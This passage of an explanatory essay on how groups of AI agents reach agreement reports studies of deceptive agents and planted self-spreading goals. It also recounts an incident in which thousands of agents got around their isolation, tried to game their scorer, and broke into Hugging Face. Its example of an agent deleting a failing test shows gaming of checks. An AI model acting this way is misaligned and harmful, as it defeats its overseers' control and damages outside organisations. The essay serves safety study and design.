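The filter contained most of the damage that discussion could cause, but the group would have done better without discussion. The four honest agents had solved every problem before they communicated, and four is a majority of seven, so a plain vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. That vote would have needed seven model calls, while six rounds of scoring and revising take 91.

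The method is more useful when some honest agents are weak. On another mathematics test, two agents running on Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, and the stronger agents improved slightly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard the correct answers and keep its own mistake. They tested only one kind of attack, so they don't show how well the method works against a hostile agent that writes persuasive arguments.

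### When agents prefer different outcomes

Conflicting incentives can prevent agreement even when no agent is faulty or hostile. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents had to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. Half of them earned £0.20 if all the agents chose red and £0.15 if all chose blue, and the other half had the opposite payoffs. Without full agreement, no agent earned anything. Each agent could see only its neighbours' colours.

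Across twelve conditions, six open models reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%. ChatGPT 5.6-sol played under only six of those conditions and reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, or 71%. Under the same six, the open models agreed in two of 1,080 games. People had succeeded in 18% to 95% of similar games, depending on the conditions.

Jones and colleagues found that agents that often held out against most of their neighbours made agreement less likely. ChatGPT 5.6-sol held out least. It also used messages to tell its neighbours about agents they couldn't see, while the open models mostly repeated general appeals to cooperate. Two of the open models did much better when agents could message the whole network, with Mistral Large agreeing in 28 of 30 games and Qwen2.5-3B in all 30, but three larger open models still never agreed.

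The structure of the network could prevent agreement even when the model was willing to compromise. When Jones and colleagues divided the agents into nine tight clusters of four with few links between them, ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents never reached agreement if they couldn't exchange messages, and reached it in 18 of 30 games if they could. An agent in a red cluster sees mostly red neighbours, so following the local majority keeps it red even if most of the network is blue.

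A rule outside the models would help here too. Suppose a program tosses a coin and announces the winning colour. Before the toss, each agent can expect to earn £0.175. Afterwards, an agent that expects the others to obey earns at least £0.15 by joining them and nothing by refusing, so the rule works without any means of punishing agents that disobey.

### When an agent's messages don't match its moves

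The coin toss works only if every agent wants the reward. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) added an agent that did the opposite of what it promised. Four agents played five rounds of the Stag Hunt. In each round, every agent broadcast one word, then chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four chose the stag, each earned 10 points. Otherwise, agents that chose a hare earned 3 and those that chose the stag earned nothing.

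The agents ran on Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In some trials, a script replaced one agent and always broadcast "stag", then chose a hare. The table shows how often the other agents chose the stag.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deceiver | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One deceiver | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |

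One deceiver reduced full cooperation from 77% of rounds to zero, as the rules guaranteed, because catching the stag takes all four hunters. The other agents still chose the stag in about half of their moves across the five rounds. The stag is the better choice only if an agent believes there is more than a 30% chance that the other three will all choose it too, and an agent has little reason to believe that after seeing the same agent break its promise several times. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hares permanently and averaged 2.42 points per round, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying to cooperate and averaged 0.45.

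These agents could recognise the deceiver but had no way to continue without it. A designer can prevent any one agent from blocking a decision by letting the group act once enough agents have committed. When the task allows it, a program can also carry out each agent's announced move, so that an agent can't promise one thing and do another.

Suspicion alone can also be harmful. When each agent saw messages from only two of the other three, the agents fully cooperated in 5% of rounds if the prompt mentioned the restriction and in 100% if it did not. But the prompt that mentioned the restriction also asked whether it was safe to cooperate, which may have caused much of the difference. Like the warning in Berdoz and colleagues' game, this question gave honest agents a reason to distrust one another when none was hostile.

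### Agreement on a wrong value

Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their procedure can only ensure that every working processor uses the same value. Honest agents that all read the same broken thermometer, or the same false entry in a shared store, can follow the procedure correctly and still agree on the wrong temperature.

A filter can even remove the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer in the earlier example is 50, and the other four agents proposed 10, 12, 13 and 14 because they had read the same outdated report. The filter would discard 50 and return 13. The filter relies on outliers being more likely to be faulty, which is a poor assumption when most agents share a mistake.

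Shared weaknesses also make it hard to choose B, the number of Byzantine agents the group should tolerate. A group of seven agents can tolerate two Byzantine ones, but if five of the seven run on the same model, one malicious document might make all five misbehave. The designer therefore has to consider how many agents a single attack could affect. Someone who can add their own agents to the group could exceed B without attacking any existing ones.

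On a value question, an outlier may represent people the others have overlooked. Suppose the five numbers are the percentages of a transport budget that five districts want to spend on wheelchair access, and the district asking for 50% has by far the most wheelchair users. A filter would treat its request the same way as a hostile agent's number. The city would decide quickly, and no single district could manipulate the result much, but the district with the greatest need would have almost no influence on it.

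## When a group of agents settles on the wrong goal

A group of agents can end up working towards something nobody asked for, even if none of them is hostile and the group follows its voting rule correctly. Agents that work together for hours or days choose what to do next as well as how to do it, and a series of these choices can replace the goal they started with.

### Why testing each agent alone isn't enough

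Suppose an agent working alone proposes a harmful shortcut in one run out of 1,000. A developer who tests it 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the problem. If 1,200 copies then work at the same time, the chance that at least one proposes the shortcut is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the other agents can read it, a single proposal may be enough for the group to adopt the shortcut.

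A solo test also leaves out how an agent responds to other agents. An agent that would never suggest the shortcut might still take it after reading that it worked for another agent. Agents tend to follow a majority, and discussion can make them more accepting of harm in moral dilemmas. They can also divide a harmful plan into parts that each look minor. For example, one agent might find a password, another check that it works, and a third download the data.

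The group can also be safer than its members, if some of them talk the others out of a bad idea. Either way, the developer has to observe the agents together.

### From one agent's proposal to the group's goal

Suppose a team of agents has to repair a program, and automated tests show which parts still fail. One agent proposes "no failing tests" as the team's goal. Two others adopt it because it sounds like the original task and gives them something to count. One of them writes "Goal: no failing tests" in the shared notes. The next day, a new agent reads the notes and deletes a test that it can't get the program to pass. It has achieved the goal in the notes, but the program is still broken.

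Nobody in this team decided to abandon the repair. While the new goal was still a proposal, the other agents could see who had made it and object. The notes recorded only the goal the team adopted, so the new agent had no reason to treat it as one colleague's suggestion. Like a poisoned memory, the entry affects every agent that later reads it, although no attacker planted it. If the notes had kept the original instruction beside the new goal, the new agent could have compared the two.

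### A planted goal in a team of six

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, planted goals to study how they spread. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. In their main team experiment, five agents had ordinary coding tasks and could message one another. A sixth had instructions to promote a cause and could only send messages. The researchers had refined these instructions beforehand to make the cause spread.

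Two of the causes, whale welfare and AI welfare, were mostly benign. The other two were one country dominating the world and AI dominating people. Even a benign cause could take over the team's work. In one run, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 started writing code to translate whale calls.

To measure adoption, the researchers gave each agent a private memory file. At the end of the run, they told each agent it was about to lose its working context and had one last turn to save what mattered to it. Another model then scored the file from 0 to 3 for how strongly it promoted the cause, and only a score of 3 counted as adoption.

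This standard is demanding but imperfect. An agent might save a topic because everyone had just been discussing it, without making it a lasting goal, or it might adopt a cause and fail to write it down. DeepSeek V3.2 recorded nothing about AI welfare, which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute mainly to its limited capabilities.

The harmful causes spread less well than the benign ones, and how much less depended on the model. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the goal of AI dominance in some runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 never did. Adoption also fell when the sixth agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to persuade the others.

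Gemini agents that adopted a harmful cause often discussed converting or "purging" the agents that hadn't. Some of these conversations were between agents that had both started with ordinary coding instructions. The agents rarely took seriously harmful actions, but the team had a new goal and had begun to treat disagreement as an obstacle to it.

### Passing a goal to agents that weren't there

A second experiment tested whether a goal could outlast the conversation in which it began. An agent carrying a planted goal exchanged messages with a new agent. If the new agent adopted the goal, it later met another new agent, with its saved files as its only record of the first meeting. Papadopoulos and colleagues planted beliefs as well as instructions to carry out a particular action.

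When the agent had saved the instructions in a file that the program loaded automatically at start-up, it passed them on in 55% of meetings. When it had saved them elsewhere, it passed them on in 17%, mostly because it never brought them up. A goal tends to spread if each agent that holds it passes it to more than one other agent on average. To reach that level, an agent needs two meetings with new agents at the 55% rate and six at the 17% rate.

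The goal could also change as agents passed it on. In one chain, the claim that the agents' existence depended on American technology became a claim that it depended on the type of computer they were running on. The agents passed on the new version just as reliably. A group can therefore end up with a goal that nobody proposed, and a monitor that searches only for the original wording would miss it.

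A short warning almost completely stopped the planted actions from spreading. The researchers added a paragraph to the new agents' start-up instructions, warning them that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and telling them to refuse requests to do something and pass it on. In many cases, the warned agent even persuaded the other agent to remove the instructions from its own files.

The researchers also tried to defeat the warning by testing more than 150 new versions of the planted instructions on Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread beyond the first new agent, but the researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

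Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. Creating one takes effort, it may not work on another model, and an attacker often has easier options. They also searched posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to start self-spreading messages but no clear case of sustained spread. In most cases, a few accounts wrote nearly all the posts, and the activity faded when those accounts stopped. They expect the risk to grow if companies connect more specialised agents, because an attacker might then need to go through several agents to reach one with valuable permissions.

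### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of agents settled on a harmful goal that nobody had planted. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and intended each to work alone. Many found a way to exchange messages, and some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

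About 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The first message on the board was a request for help from an agent whose exercise was impossible to solve in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are like this. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and their aim soon shifted from solving the exercises to tricking the program that would score them.

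About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same exercise and a larger computing budget. The first agent gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the second agent began assigning work to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work traceable to the second agent.

The first agent also mistakenly told its successor that the scorer would reject answers obtained in an unintended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, the group spent days trying to get around the imagined check, and it attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

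On 11 July, after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and 97 were interested in the scorer, 25 had an assignment or a share of the work, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

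At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Others objected to particular steps. When one agent asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that cast the veto had also helped the attack by finding the login details that gave the group access to Hugging Face accounts.

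The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting people to the others' behaviour, but none that did. Some of the agents thought reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it.

These findings have substantial limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and agreed on seven questions with them. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used free computing credits for the analysis.

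They had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. They couldn't run the internal model themselves. Because the records were so long, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

### What the experiment and the incident can show about cause

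Papadopoulos and colleagues could change one condition and keep the others the same, so when the planted actions spread only among agents without the warning, the warning is the most likely cause of the difference. Their experiment also shows that one agent can pass a goal to another through messages alone. It can't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the goals and refined the messages.

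The Hugging Face incident shows that a harmful joint goal can develop without anyone planting it. But the incident had no comparison group, so it is harder to tell how much the agents influenced one another. Most were copies of one model, and many faced impossible exercises, so they might have reached the same bad idea separately. Some agents did have the same idea separately. The agent that started the main message board didn't know that a group of agents had set up a smaller one several hours earlier.

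Agents shared login details and methods that worked on the board, which clearly made the attack easier. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. However, the rise from 20% to more than 90% doesn't show that agents joined because others had, since news of a working method gave them a practical reason to join as well as an example to follow.

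An experiment could separate these explanations by giving copies of the same model the same exercises in a simulation. Some copies would work alone, some would see only the technical discoveries, and some would also see how many others had joined. If the third group attacked much more often than the second, that would be evidence of conformity.

Training is another possible cause. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

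### Safeguards for the whole group

Of the safeguards considered here, warning agents to distrust instructions that include a request to repeat them has the strongest experimental support, but it addresses a narrow problem. In the Hugging Face incident, agents shared discoveries mostly because they seemed useful, so the warning might have made little difference.

A group also needs fixed limits that no vote can change, such as a ban on accessing other organisations' computers. A program outside the agents' control has to enforce these limits, because written instructions aren't enough. ExploitGym's instructions allowed only the intended method, and the agents put great effort into getting around that rule. External enforcement can also fail, as OpenAI's attempt to keep the agents apart did. After Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some of those still running recorded that their login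 details no longer worked. This is only weak evidence that the lockout stopped the attack, since most of the agents had already stopped running.

Preventing agents from changing their own start-up files might also slow the spread of a goal. The transmission rates of 55% and 17% suggest that it would, but the agents in that experiment chose where to save the instructions, and those that chose the start-up file may have been more committed to them. An experiment could test this directly by locking the file and measuring the spread again.

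A right to refuse lets an agent stay out of an action without losing its place in the group. The incident shows that some agents will use such a right, and that a refusal can stop a step if the others respect it. But one refusal may achieve little, since about 700 agents joined the attack anyway. In another case, an agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody answered, so the agent went ahead. Silence shouldn't count as consent, especially for actions the group can't undo. A refusal could pause such an action until a person has reviewed it, although a hostile agent could then cause delays by refusing everything.

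Conflicts of values should go to people who have the authority to settle them. Suppose the repair team could finish on time only by using a customer's private data. The agents may disagree about whether the deadline justifies this, but they can't vote to give permission on the customer's behalf. They need a way to contact a responsible person and instructions that make reporting part of the task. The incident shows what can happen when agents see no way to report a conflict, but neither study tested whether they would have used one if they'd had it.

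Since agents may miss such conflicts, a program could send a case to a person whenever an agent changes the written goal or proposes an action that affects an outsider. The person would need to see the original instruction, the proposed change and any objections. Sending everything would not work, because nobody could review 70,000 messages and files in time to intervene.

Finally, designers can test the whole group, as *Mind Viruses* did on a small scale. They could plant a harmless goal in one agent, let the group work, and count how many agents still pursue it after new members replace the original ones. The test should use the same models, memory and connections as the real system, because results from one arrangement may not carry over to another. For example, GPT-5.4 never adopted the goal of AI dominance in the coding team, but in the chain of meetings it was about as likely as Claude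 Haiku 4.5 to adopt and pass on planted actions.

A test with six agents can miss behaviour that appears only among hundreds. Larger tests are more informative but also more dangerous. The designer has to contain the group as strictly as if it were already in use, because agents can do harm during a test, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.
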